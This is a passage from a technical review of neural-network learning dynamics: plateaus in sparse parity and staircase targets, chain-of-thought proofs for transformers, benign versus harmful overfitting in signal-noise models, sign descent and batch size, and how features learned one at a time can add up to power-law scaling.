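The bound does not apply to algorithms that look at examples individually. If the labels contain no errors, each example is a linear equation about which bits are relevant, and a program can solve the whole system by Gaussian elimination. This takes a number of samples proportional to n and about n³ operations, whatever k is (Kim and Suzuki, 2024, *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*). Researchers have also constructed unusual networks in which training on single examples amounts to such an algorithm. The long plateau therefore results from learning from averaged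 gradients rather than from parity itself.

### Targets with stepping stones

A product of many bits becomes much easier to learn if the target also contains products of fewer of them. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets that depend on the same three bits:

- z₁z₂z₃
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

A method that keeps its features fixed and trains only the last layer needs on the order of n³ samples to learn either the sum or the single product. A two-layer network whose features adapt can learn the sum from a number of samples proportional to n, but it can't learn the single product from that few.

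The formula for the first gradient explains the difference. The term z₁ in the sum correlates directly with the first bit, so that bit's weight soon grows. The neuron is then active mainly when z₁ is +1, or mainly when it is −1. For the second bit, the term z₁z₂ contributes the average of z₁z₂·z₂·active, which is the average of z₁·active. This average is small at first, because z₁ is one of n bits with equal influence on the neuron. It becomes large once the first weight has grown, so the second weight grows too. Once neurons respond to the first two bits together, the term z₁z₂z₃ makes the third weight grow in the same way.

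A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The sum z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has the property because the single bits can come first. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃z₄ adds two new bits wherever it is placed. Abbe and colleagues proved that the property is necessary for learning with a number of samples proportional to n, and that it is sufficient except for rare, highly symmetric targets.

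Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) later extended the idea, in *SGD learning on neural networks*, to targets with larger gaps between the terms. The leap of a target is the largest number of new bits that any term adds, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that a network trained on a fresh example at each step needs about n^(L−1) steps for a leap L of at least 2, and about n steps for a leap of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with n = 100 a staircase of four terms, from z₁ to z₁z₂z₃z₄, would take about 100 steps, and the product z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone would take about a million.

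A partial staircase also helps. Adding the product of the first k bits to a target that is a product of 2k bits lowers the exponent from 2k − 1 to k − 1. These lower-degree terms must be part of the target because the network cannot create them, so it matters a great deal whether the labels reflect partial solutions.

In one simulation, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons with n = 100 input bits to learn the sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the previous one. The error fell in four separate drops, after roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps, which matches leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. Between drops, the network stayed near a saddle point until it had learned the next group of bits. A single smooth training process can thus produce several plateaus, whose lengths depend on how many new features the next term requires at once.

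The general rule is still a conjecture. The proof covers a class of polynomials with Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks, trained one layer at a time with an extra step that keeps the weights bounded. The proof also implies that progress during a plateau may not yet be useful in practice. If first-layer training stops too early by more than a logarithmic factor, a network with few neurons cannot fit a single product at all, even with the best possible output weights.

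### Intermediate steps for transformers

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. For parity, these steps can serve the same purpose as the lower terms of a staircase. Kim and Suzuki studied parities in which the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to the input length. Gradients from the final answer alone then contain so little information that exponentially small errors can hide it.

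They divided the task into products of two values. With eight relevant bits, the transformer first produces four products of pairs, then two products of these, then the answer, for seven new tokens in all. Their model has one attention layer, whose scores depend only on position, followed by a fixed function that turns an average of 1 or −1 into 1 and an average of 0 into −1. When attention is split equally between two bits, their average is 1 or −1 if they agree and 0 if they differ, so the function returns their product. The model therefore only has to learn which pair to attend to for each new token.

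At the start, the attention is spread evenly, and the function after it is nearly a constant plus a multiple of the squared average. The gradient for the attention paid to token j then depends mainly on the average of

target × x_j × (average of all earlier tokens)

If x_j is one of the target's two factors, multiplying the target by x_j leaves the other factor, which is among the earlier tokens, so the result is positive. For any other token, the result is zero. This is the k = 2 case from the table of Fourier coefficients, where the signal is strong. Kim and Suzuki proved that one large gradient step finds all the pairs at once if training uses teacher forcing, meaning the model receives the correct earlier steps as input while it learns each new one.

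Without teacher forcing, later steps build on the model's own earlier outputs, which are useless at first. Kim and Suzuki added data that reveal whether a previous step was informative and a filter that blanks out the output if it was not. The model then learns the tree from the bottom up, and the number of training steps grows with the logarithm of k. With or without teacher forcing, Kim and Suzuki built the two-bit product function into the model, and the training data supplied the decomposition. The proof therefore shows how quickly attention can learn steps it is given, but not how a model could discover them.

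In *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared training on such chains by supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates a written chain, and by reinforcement learning, where it produces its own chain and receives a reward. With reinforcement learning, the transformer learns the whole chain in one update if every step earns a separate reward. Supervised fine-tuning without teacher forcing takes one update per level of the tree, so eight relevant bits take three updates.

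The reason is that the two methods score later steps differently. The reward compares a later step with what would have been correct given the model's previous step, whether or not that previous step was right. A step can therefore receive useful feedback before the earlier ones work. The supervised loss compares the step with a fixed label computed from the original input, which the model cannot match until it has learned the earlier steps. Teacher forcing removes this obstacle, so supervised fine-tuning also learns all steps together. Lyu and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the feedback on intermediate steps and warn against attributing it to reinforcement learning itself.

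Rewarding only the final answer hardly helps, even if the model writes out a chain of intermediate steps. For a parity chosen at random from all 2ⁿ parities of n bits, the variance of the target-dependent part of the gradient shrinks exponentially with n. Lyu and colleagues obtained their positive results for products, "and" and "or" with a mask that lets each step read only the level before it. They call this transformer "pretrained", but they set the mask by hand.

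Intermediate steps can also let a transformer use what it learned on one task to solve another. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) studies the parity of a whole string, that is, whether it contains an even number of b's. A one-layer transformer trained only on a simpler task, called even pairs, can find this parity without further training if it applies its own predictions repeatedly. Even pairs only requires checking whether the first and last characters match, so each application again combines just two bits.

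### What transformers can express and what they learn

Researchers have constructed weights that let a transformer compute the parity of a string in one pass, but trained transformers usually fail at this task on long strings. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) try to explain this failure by the volume of weight space that a function occupies. They use a function's sensitivity on a string, which is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. A parity of k bits has sensitivity k on every string. The majority function has sensitivity zero on most strings, because a single flip changes the output only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

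They proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely has low sensitivity on many strings once the inputs are long enough. Weights that compute a parity on strings of every length therefore occupy zero volume in weight space, so random initialization almost surely doesn't produce them. The same holds for the function that returns the first bit, although its sensitivity is only 1. In experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training, and transformers reliably learned the majority function.

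Gradient descent may still reach a set of solutions that has zero volume. In the two-weight model, the exact solutions ab = s form a curve with no area, yet gradient flow converges to it. The theorem concerns arbitrarily long inputs, so it does not contradict the result of Barak and colleagues, whose transformer learned sparse parities on inputs of up to 30 bits. But it suggests that success at these lengths may not carry over to much longer inputs.

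Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, study the same gap in terms of the number of training examples. They write the target as a sum of parities and derive an upper bound on test error that increases with the number of terms and the number of bits in each. For the parity of a whole string, the bound grows linearly with the string's length if the model uses a chain of thought, and exponentially if it does not. The derivation assumes that training has already found weights that fit every example and are at least as small, and as insensitive to perturbation, as those of a hand-built solution. The result therefore gives a reason why a transformer that fits its training examples may still fail on new ones, but it does not estimate how long the plateau lasts.

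## Signal against noise: when a network learns the pattern and when it memorises

A network that fits all its training examples may have learned a pattern they share, or it may have memorised each one separately. Only learning the pattern helps with new examples, but the training loss can look the same in both cases. Theorists study which of the two happens by using artificial data that contain one pattern and a lot of noise. On such data, both kinds of learning follow growth equations like those for small products of weights, and whichever becomes large first removes the error that was driving the other.

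### The signal-noise patch model

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) used a simple model of signal and noise in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch is y·μ, where the signal vector μ is the same for all examples. The other is a noise patch ξ, made of random numbers drawn afresh for each example, perpendicular to μ and unrelated to the label. In a photograph of a car, the wheel would be the signal and the background would be the noise.

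The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ√d)

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal vector and σ the standard deviation of each number in the noise patch. A noise patch in many dimensions has a length close to σ√d, so the ratio compares the lengths of the two patches.

If d is much larger than the number of examples n, noise patches from different examples are almost perpendicular. A network can store each training example's noise together with its label, much as an associative memory stores pairs of words, and classify the whole training set correctly without using μ. A network that does this performs no better than chance on new examples, because their noise is different.

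The network is a small convolutional one, so it applies the same neurons to both patches and adds the results. It has m neurons for each label. A neuron with weights w outputs max(0, w·x)^q for a patch x, where q is greater than 2. Only these first-layer weights are trainable.

### Two overlaps with the same growth equation

Each gradient step adds a multiple of μ and multiples of the training noise patches to a neuron's weights, and nothing else. Two kinds of quantity therefore describe its progress: its overlap with the signal, u = w·μ, and its overlap with the noise of each example, v = w·ξ. For a neuron that votes for +1, take both overlaps as positive and the example's label as +1. While the network's output is still close to zero, and up to a constant that both equations share, gradient flow gives

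du/dt = (‖μ‖²/2) · u^(q−1)

dv/dt = (‖ξ‖²/n) · v^(q−1)

The signal has an advantage because about half of all examples push u in the same direction, while only one example pushes v, with a weight of 1/n in the average loss. But noise patches may have a much larger norm than the signal, which makes v start higher and grow faster. With random starting weights of size σ₀, the overlaps u and v typically start at sizes of about σ₀‖μ‖ and σ₀‖ξ‖, respectively.

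For q = 3, both equations have the form dx/dt = x², apart from the constants. Solving them for general q gives

(time for noise) / (time for signal) ≈ n · SNR^q / 2

Two of the q powers come from the growth rates, and the other q − 2 come from the starting overlaps.

As an example, take q = 3, noise patches of length 1, a signal of length 0.2 and starting weights of size 0.01. The ratio is 0.2, its cube is 0.008, and the two times are equal at n = 250. With ten times more or ten times fewer examples, the equations give:

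| Examples | n · SNR³ | First overlap to reach 1 | Time | The other overlap by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 20 | signal | 24,950 | noise, from 0.0100 to 0.0111 |
| 25 | 0.2 | noise | 2,475 | signal, from 0.0020 to 0.0022 |

In both cases the slower overlap has grown by only 11 per cent by the time the faster one removes most of the error. The run with 25 examples also leaves its plateau ten times sooner, so an early drop in training loss can be a sign of memorisation.

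Cao and colleagues proved that this happens in the full network. If n·SNR^q is large enough, gradient descent reaches any desired training loss ε with a test loss of at most 6ε + exp(−n²), which they call benign overfitting. If 1/(n·SNR^q) is large enough instead, training loss also reaches ε, but test loss remains at a constant level, which is harmful overfitting. The thresholds for "large enough" include logarithmic factors, and the theorem doesn't cover the range between the two conditions. The proof also needs a very high dimension (at least of order m⁴n⁴ for q = 3) to keep the noise patches from interfering with each other. It requires q > 2, which excludes the ordinary ReLU, but *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) covers that case.

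### What the random start contributes

The table used typical starting overlaps, but the neuron with the largest overlap learns first. The starting weights are drawn from a bell curve, so the overlaps follow one too. The largest of 100 overlaps is on average 2.5 times their standard deviation, and the largest of 10,000 is 3.9 times. Cao and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest signal overlap lies between 0.5 and √(2 ln(8m/δ)) times σ₀‖μ‖. For q = 3, the time to learn is inversely proportional to the starting overlap, so having 100 neurons shortens it by a factor of 2.5, and adding 9,900 more shortens it by only about another third.

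The random start also speeds up the memorising of noise, by slightly more than it speeds up the learning of the signal. There is one signal but a separate noise patch for every example, so with 100 neurons and 1,250 positive examples there are 125,000 starting overlaps with noise. The largest is about 4.4 times the typical size. In the case with 2,500 examples, the network would then learn the signal at about time 10,000 and first memorise a noise patch at about time 57,000. The signal still comes first, but the ratio between the two times has fallen from ten to less than six. Close to the threshold, such differences can decide the outcome, which helps explain why the theorem leaves a gap there.

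### The threshold in transformers

In *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to a simplified vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens. Of the M tokens in each example, one is a signal vector, μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the label, and the rest are noise. The model has one softmax attention layer with separate query, key and value matrices, followed by a fixed linear layer. Under plain gradient descent, benign overfitting requires N·SNR² to be at least of order 1, where N is the number of examples, and overfitting is harmful if N·SNR² is at most of order 1.

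The exponent is 2 because the output is linear in the value weights. Their overlaps with signal and noise therefore grow at constant rates at first, proportional to ‖μ‖²/2 and ‖ξ‖²/N, and the size of the random start no longer matters much. Jiang and colleagues divide training into three stages:

1. The value weights learn the signal until their overlap with it is at least 3M times their overlap with any noise token. Attention is still close to even.
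2. The value weights' overlap with the signal grows linearly, and the query-key weights move attention from noise to signal. Each change speeds up the other.
3. The loss approaches zero, and growth slows to a logarithmic rate.

As in the word-association models, the value weights have to learn something before the query-key weights receive a useful gradient. In the harmful case, the same feedback favours noise. Attention may be less focused on new examples than on the training set, because the query-key weights were not trained on the new noise tokens. The model still classifies these examples correctly because its value weights respond to the signal.

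Jiang and colleagues tested the threshold with 2 to 20 training examples, 16 tokens and signal-to-noise ratios (SNR) from 0.16 to 15.6. They trained each model to a loss of 0.01 and marked where the test loss exceeded 0.2. The boundary closely followed the curve N·SNR² = 1000, which supports the exponent, but 1000 seems far from "order 1". Most of the difference probably comes from one noise token in each example, which the proof assumes is much stronger than the others. It was 20 times stronger in the experiment, but SNR is defined by the weaker tokens. Measured against the strong token, the boundary would lie at 1000/20², or 2.5. The experiment was also far outside the theorem's range. If the theorem's unknown constants were 1, it would require about two billion dimensions for 20 examples, and the model had 1,024.

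They conclude that transformers need fewer examples than convolutional networks when the ratio is below 1. At a ratio of 0.2, 1/SNR² is 25 and 1/SNR³ is 125. But the growth equations suggest that this advantage comes from the linear value path and has little to do with attention. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also points to this. It studies a similar model trained on inputs that an adversary had slightly altered, and it does not need the extra-strong noise token. With moderate alterations, attention stayed almost even and the transformer behaved like a linear model. Benign overfitting was still possible under a condition involving N·SNR², though with a stricter constant that depends on the target loss.

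Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, object that Jiang and colleagues use no wrong labels. When every label is right, a model can fit the training set by learning only the signal, so its low test loss does not show that fitting noise is harmless. Magen and colleagues flipped a small share of the labels. With a suitable step size, their one-head model fitted every label after two steps of gradient descent, and its test error was barely above the share of flipped labels. The model placed enough attention on the signal in correctly labelled examples, and most of its attention on the noise in flipped ones.

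Their result also helps to separate the effect of the random start from that of the data. All weights start at zero, so there are no starting overlaps, yet the required signal-to-noise ratio is still of order 1/√n, the same condition on n·SNR². The largest starting overlap therefore matters in the convolutional model, where growth depends on a power of the current overlap, but not in this attention model. The heat map of Jiang and colleagues can't test this, because they varied only the number of examples and the signal strength.

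### Sign descent removes the advantage of a shared signal

Most transformers are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each weight's slope by the typical recent size of that slope, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate, however small its slope. Without the averaging, Adam becomes sign descent, in which each weight moves by exactly the learning rate.

*On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses this method on a version of the patch model. The signal occupies one coordinate. Each noise patch has s nonzero coordinates in random positions, so the noise in different examples rarely overlaps. The transformer again has softmax attention and a linear output.

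Sign descent removes the shared signal's advantage. Under gradient descent, the factor 1/n slows the memorisation of any one example. Sign descent discards this factor because the sign of a slope does not depend on its size. One experiment used 20 examples, a signal of length 1, and noise patches with 80 nonzero coordinates and a length of about 2. At the start of gradient descent, the value weights' overlap with the signal would grow at a rate of 1, five times faster than their overlap with each noise patch, which would grow at 4/20. Under sign descent, the signal overlap changes by the learning rate at each step, while the noise overlap changes by the learning rate times the sum of the absolute values of the 80 coordinates, which is about 14.

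In the same experiment, with a learning rate of 0.0001, training went through four stages:

| Steps | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The value weights begin to memorise the noise, at a steady rate |
| 2 to 10 | For each noise patch, a neuron's query and key overlaps take the same sign |
| 10 to 40 | The sums of these noise overlaps fix the signs of the query and key overlaps with the signal |
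| 40 to 2,000 | Attention from the noise patch to the signal patch falls to zero, then the remaining noise overlaps change sign to match the query's overlap with the signal |

Attention stays close to one half through the first three stages. According to the theory, the training loss is still of order 1 at the end of the fourth stage, and only then falls exponentially. Test loss remains at a constant level. By the end, the attention layer puts all its weight on the noise patch. Li and colleagues prove this only for strong noise, whose length is at least of order n² times the signal's. The simulation used much weaker noise, so it suggests that the stages also occur outside the range of the proof.

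Li and colleagues examined the effect of the random start on the second stage by recording the signs of the query and key overlaps for 2,000 neuron-example pairs. The signs matched in 1,035 pairs at the start, about as many as chance predicts, and in 1,967 by step 10. Of the pairs that matched at the start, 93 per cent kept their sign. Of those that began with opposite signs, 467 became positive and 471 negative. The starting weights thus largely determined which sign a neuron took, but not whether the model memorised the noise.

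### How well sign descent stands in for Adam

One reason to study sign descent comes from results on language tasks. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) found that Adam's advantage over gradient descent grows with batch size, even though larger batches contain less sampling noise, so the advantage seems to come from the update rule itself. Li and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that sign descent closes much of the gap when each step uses the full training set.

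On the synthetic data, Adam went through nearly the same stages, except that the query overlaps with noise did not change sign at the end. Li and colleagues attribute this to Adam's averaging over past slopes. They also trained a two-layer transformer to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s with random noise around the edges. Gradient descent had a lower test loss than sign descent or Adam at every noise level. But they adjusted gradient descent's learning rate to each noise level and used a single rate for the other two, which may have favoured it somewhat.

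All these runs used the full training set at every step, and batch size can affect whether a network learns the pattern or memorises. In *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that in a two-layer convolutional network, Adam with large batches fits the training set but does no better than chance on new examples. With small batches, it also fits the training set but has almost no test error. The signal is present in every batch, so the weights that learn it move at every step. The weights that fit one example's noise receive a useful gradient only when that example is in the batch. Between those steps, weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) removes most of what they have gained.

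Small batches therefore restore the advantage that the signal loses under sign descent. Tang and colleagues point out that Adam with small batches behaves differently from full-batch Adam even as the learning rate approaches zero, so the usual assumption of an infinite batch may lead to the opposite result for Adam. In tests with two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, test error rose sharply once the batch size passed a critical value. Tang and colleagues concede that some modern image models do well with large batches, so architecture and normalisation probably matter too.

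*Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) finds that larger batches speed up the early progress of sign descent but make no difference to plain stochastic gradient descent. The speed-up grows roughly with the square root of the batch size until it saturates. The batch size that lowers the training loss in the fewest steps may therefore encourage memorisation.

### Where text differs from patches

In the patch model, the label can be read from one vector, whereas in sparse parity it can't be read from any single bit. The patch model can therefore explain the competition between learning a pattern and memorising examples, but not how a network learns to combine features.

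The noise also differs from the irrelevant words in a sentence, because every noise patch is new and almost perpendicular to all others, while words such as "the" recur in millions of sentences. A gradient step on one text changes the predictions for many others, so the weights for irrelevant words aren't tied to a single example. Language models also see much of their training text only once or a few times, so their weights have little chance to build up an overlap with a particular passage. Li and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both leave language data to future work. Even within the model, the data source alone doesn't determine the signal-to-noise ratio, since repeating the relevant token in an example strengthens the signal.

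Finally, text contains many signals. When each label has several perpendicular signals, a two-layer ReLU network may not separate them. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that each neuron converges to a weighted average of them. Signals in text also differ in frequency. In the growth equation for u, a signal that occurs in only k of the n examples grows in proportion to k/n, so the threshold depends on k instead of n. A network could therefore learn a common pattern and memorise the few examples of a rare one in the same text.

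## Many features of different strength, learned one by one

Text contains thousands of useful regularities, and some are much stronger than others. The loss of a language model falls smoothly for most of training. This can happen even if the model learns each regularity suddenly after a separate plateau, as long as the drops in loss come at different times and most of them are small. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a network that has to learn many features at once, and derives when the network learns each one.

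### The target and its information exponent

The input x consists of d independent random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. The target is a sum of P functions, each of which depends on a single direction:

f(x) = a₁·σ(v₁·x) + a₂·σ(v₂·x) + … + a_P·σ(v_P·x)

The directions v₁ to v_P are perpendicular and have length one. The number a_p is the strength of feature p, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The network is a sum of m neurons of the same form. The direction of each neuron's weight vector determines what the neuron responds to, and the vector's squared length is the neuron's output weight. Training minimises squared error, with a fresh example at each step.

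How long training takes to find a direction depends on σ. We can write σ as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, a family with one member per degree: 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on. For inputs from a bell curve, the product of two different members averages to zero, just as different parities are uncorrelated on random bits. The information exponent of σ is the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero weight in this sum. For example, z³ − 3z has exponent 3 because it is the degree-3 member itself, while z³ has exponent 1 because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, which includes the degree-1 member z.

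Let u be the overlap between a neuron's direction and v_p. If the information exponent is k, the slope that turns the neuron towards v_p is proportional to a_p·u^(k−1) while u is small. For k = 1 the slope is constant, so learning starts at once. For k = 2 the overlap grows exponentially, and for larger k it grows faster than that. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.01 with v_p, so for k = 4 the slope starts at about a millionth of a_p.

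*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the information exponent. It showed that, except in the simplest tasks, gradient descent uses almost all of its data to find a direction that overlaps noticeably with the right one, after which the loss drops quickly. For an exponent k above 2, the number of examples grows like d^(k−1), where d is the number of inputs. This is the same power as for a product of k bits in the parity task. With k = 4, doubling d requires about eight times as many examples.

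### Strength, starting overlap and learning time

Ren and colleagues assume that σ is even and has an information exponent above 2. Under gradient flow, the network then learns feature p at the time

T_p = 1 / (k(k − 2) · c² · a_p · u₀^(k−2))

where u₀ is the starting overlap of the neuron that ends up learning the feature, and c is the weight of the lowest Hermite term in σ. The time is inversely proportional to the strength and to a power of the starting overlap.

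For k = 4 and c = 1, the squared overlap s = u² follows

ds/dt = 8·a_p·s²

until it is no longer small. This is the equation dx/dt = x² again, apart from a constant, and its solution is s(t) = 1/(1/s₀ − 8·a_p·t).

A weaker feature can therefore be learned first. Suppose that feature A has strength 1 and a squared starting overlap of 0.001, which is typical for 1,000 dimensions. Feature B is half as strong, but its best neuron happens to start with a squared overlap of 0.003. The formula gives a learning time of 125 for A and 83 for B. At time 80, the squared overlap is 0.075 for B and still below 0.003 for A.

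Ren and colleagues find the order in which many neurons learn many features. For each pair of a neuron and a feature, they multiply the feature's strength by u₀^(k−2). The pair with the largest product comes first. They then cross out that neuron and that feature, pick the largest remaining product, and repeat. Someone who knew the features could therefore work out the order of learning from the starting weights.

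### How learned features make room for the next

This procedure crosses out each feature after its turn because a learned feature no longer contributes to the error. Once a neuron points along v_p, its length grows quickly until its output matches a_p·σ(v_p·x), which removes that term from the difference between target and output. Other neurons that had begun to turn towards v_p then no longer have a gradient pulling them that way. They are still close to their starting directions, so they can learn other features.

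In earlier proofs, the first layer was often trained to maximise the average product of output and target, which does not subtract what the network has already learned. Neurons therefore keep learning the strongest feature, and the number needed grows exponentially as the weakest feature's strength shrinks. Ren and colleagues use squared error and need only slightly more neurons than features (P·log P is enough for P features).

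The argument requires very small starting weights, so that neurons hardly affect each other before they have settled into a direction. It also requires the features to be perpendicular, so that fitting one leaves the error from the others unchanged.

### From steps to a power law

Now let the strengths fall as a power of rank, a_p = p^(−β), with β above 1/2. If all starting overlaps are equal, the network learns feature p at a time proportional to p^β, and the loss drops by an amount proportional to p^(−2β). For β = 1, with the time of the first drop as the unit, the first four features give:

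| Feature | Strength | Time | Share of initial loss removed | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 61% | 39% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 15% | 24% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 7% | 17% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 4% | 13% |

The first drop would be obvious in any plot. The hundredth removes only one per cent of the loss that is left by then, although the network learns that feature just as abruptly. In general, the loss after feature p is the sum of all later drops, which is roughly proportional to p^(1−2β). Since p grows like t^(1/β), the total loss falls as

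t^(−(2β−1)/β)

For β = 1 this is 1/t, so each doubling of the training time halves the loss.

Random starting overlaps change the order in which features are learned, mostly late in the sequence. To be learned before feature 1, feature 2 must start with twice its squared overlap, while feature 101 needs only one per cent more than feature 100 to be learned before it. Swaps between such close neighbours hardly change the total, and Ren and colleagues prove that the power law still holds up to constant factors.

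A network with m neurons can learn only about m features, which limits how low its loss can go. In a simulation with d = 2,048, P = 1,024 and β = 0.8, the loss fell smoothly and then levelled off at each network width tested. The theory predicts that, with the best width for each amount of computation, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of computation. The measured slope was only slightly steeper. The proof requires far more dimensions per feature than the simulation had, so the result seems to hold beyond the conditions covered by the proof.

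The power law also appears when plateaus are short. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) studies the case σ(z) = z² − 1, which has information exponent 2. Each plateau then lasts only about log d divided by the feature's strength. The network still learns the features one by one, and the total loss follows a power law with the same exponent. Because each overlap grows exponentially, its starting value affects the timing only through its logarithm, and strength alone determines the order in which features are learned.

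### Earlier models with separate skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had proposed a similar explanation for language models. They assume that knowledge comes in separate units, called quanta, and that a network has either learned a unit or not. Networks learn the most frequently used units first, and the share of examples in which the n-th unit is useful is proportional to n^(−(α+1)). The loss that remains after a network has learned n units is then proportional to n^(−α). If the time to learn a unit is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss falls as t^(−α/(α+1)). Michaud, Liu and colleagues assume that each unit is learned abruptly, whereas Ren and colleagues derive this from gradient descent.

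To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built multitask sparse parity, a dataset of 500 sparse parity tasks. Each task depends on its own three bits out of 100, and extra control bits indicate which task an example belongs to. Task frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. In a network with one hidden layer, the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over all tasks fell smoothly.

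Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) gave equations for this dataset in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. Their model already contains the correct parity function for every task and only has to learn how much of each to use. That amount is the product of two weights, so each task follows the S-shaped curve of the two-weight model, at a speed proportional to the task's frequency. A real network takes longer because it must also find the relevant bits. Nam and colleagues measured this delay in a network trained on a single task and summarised it in one constant, which they used to predict correctly when a network with five tasks would begin to learn each of them. The network took longer than predicted to finish a task, because several neurons contribute to it and grow at different rates.

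They also trained a transformer on five tasks with α = 0.9. The time at which it began to learn task n was proportional to n^1.9, as the model predicts, so it took about 21 times as long to begin learning the fifth task as the first. This relation may depend on the optimiser. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) suggests that with sign descent, the time for the n-th skill grows only in proportion to n.

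The control bits make the problem easier than the one Ren and colleagues solved, since each example belongs to exactly one task. In their problem, every example contains all the features, and any neuron's weight vector can turn towards any of them.

The evidence is weaker for real text. Michaud and colleagues compared open language models of different sizes from the Pythia family. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They take this as a sign that most predictions use several units, though they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The sharp drops could also be noise, because each size was trained only once.

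They then grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients in the smallest Pythia model. If the groups correspond to units, the rate at which loss falls with model size implies that group size should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the prediction but is a weak test of it, because the measurement is consistent with any exponent between about −1.04 and −1.44.

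### When an easy feature delays a hard one

In Ren and colleagues' target, learning one feature does not slow down the others. This changes when two features predict the same label. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies a label that equals a parity of c bits, called the core feature. A parity of fewer bits, called the spurious feature, agrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples. Spurious features are common in practice. For example, a bird classifier may rely on the water in the background.

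The spurious feature has a head start if it combines fewer bits, because its first gradient is larger. With 101 bits in total, two spurious bits, four core bits and λ = 0.9, the formulas of Qiu and colleagues give the spurious bits a gradient about 80 times larger. Once the network has learned the spurious feature, it predicts the label with confidence λ. Under cross-entropy loss, the influence of each example on the weights is proportional to the remaining error. This is 1 − λ for the examples where the two features agree and λ for the rest, so the average is 2λ(1 − λ). Before training it was 1/2. The gradient for the core feature is therefore smaller by a factor of

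4λ(1 − λ)

which is 0.36 for λ = 0.9 and 0.04 for λ = 0.99.

In experiments, two-layer networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or λ was higher. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay. But the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99. Separate groups of neurons came to represent the two features, and at high λ the spurious group kept its weights after the networks had learned the core feature. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced the networks' reliance on the spurious group.

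The order was less clear for staircase targets, where the network learned parts of both features at the same time. Several methods for removing spurious features assume that a network stopped early has learned only the spurious feature, and they failed on these data. The theory covers single phases of training and assumes that the two groups of neurons stay separate, so it does not predict the whole course of learning.

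### Does a smooth loss imply hidden steps?

Ziyin and colleagues point out that steps of suitable size and timing can add up to any decreasing loss curve. Other mechanisms also produce power laws, so a smooth curve is not evidence for or against hidden steps.

One of them needs only a softmax and cross-entropy loss. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a single layer to predict distributions in which one answer is nearly certain. The layer soon learned which answer should score highest, then mainly increased the size b of the scores, since a softmax needs large scores to give one answer nearly all the probability. The remaining loss comes from examples in which two answers almost tie, and it shrinks like 1/b. The slope of the loss with respect to b therefore shrinks like 1/b², so over training time t, b grows as t^(1/3)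 and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). The loss follows this power law even though the data contain none and the network learns nothing in steps.

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, found the same behaviour when the softmax is inside the model, as in attention. In Pythia models, the loss fell with an exponent close to 1/3. The scores in some attention heads grew at the predicted rate late in training, but those in the output layer did not. They also trained a small Pythia model to match another model's output scores directly, which bypasses the output softmax. The loss still approached the one-third law, so the output softmax cannot be the only cause.

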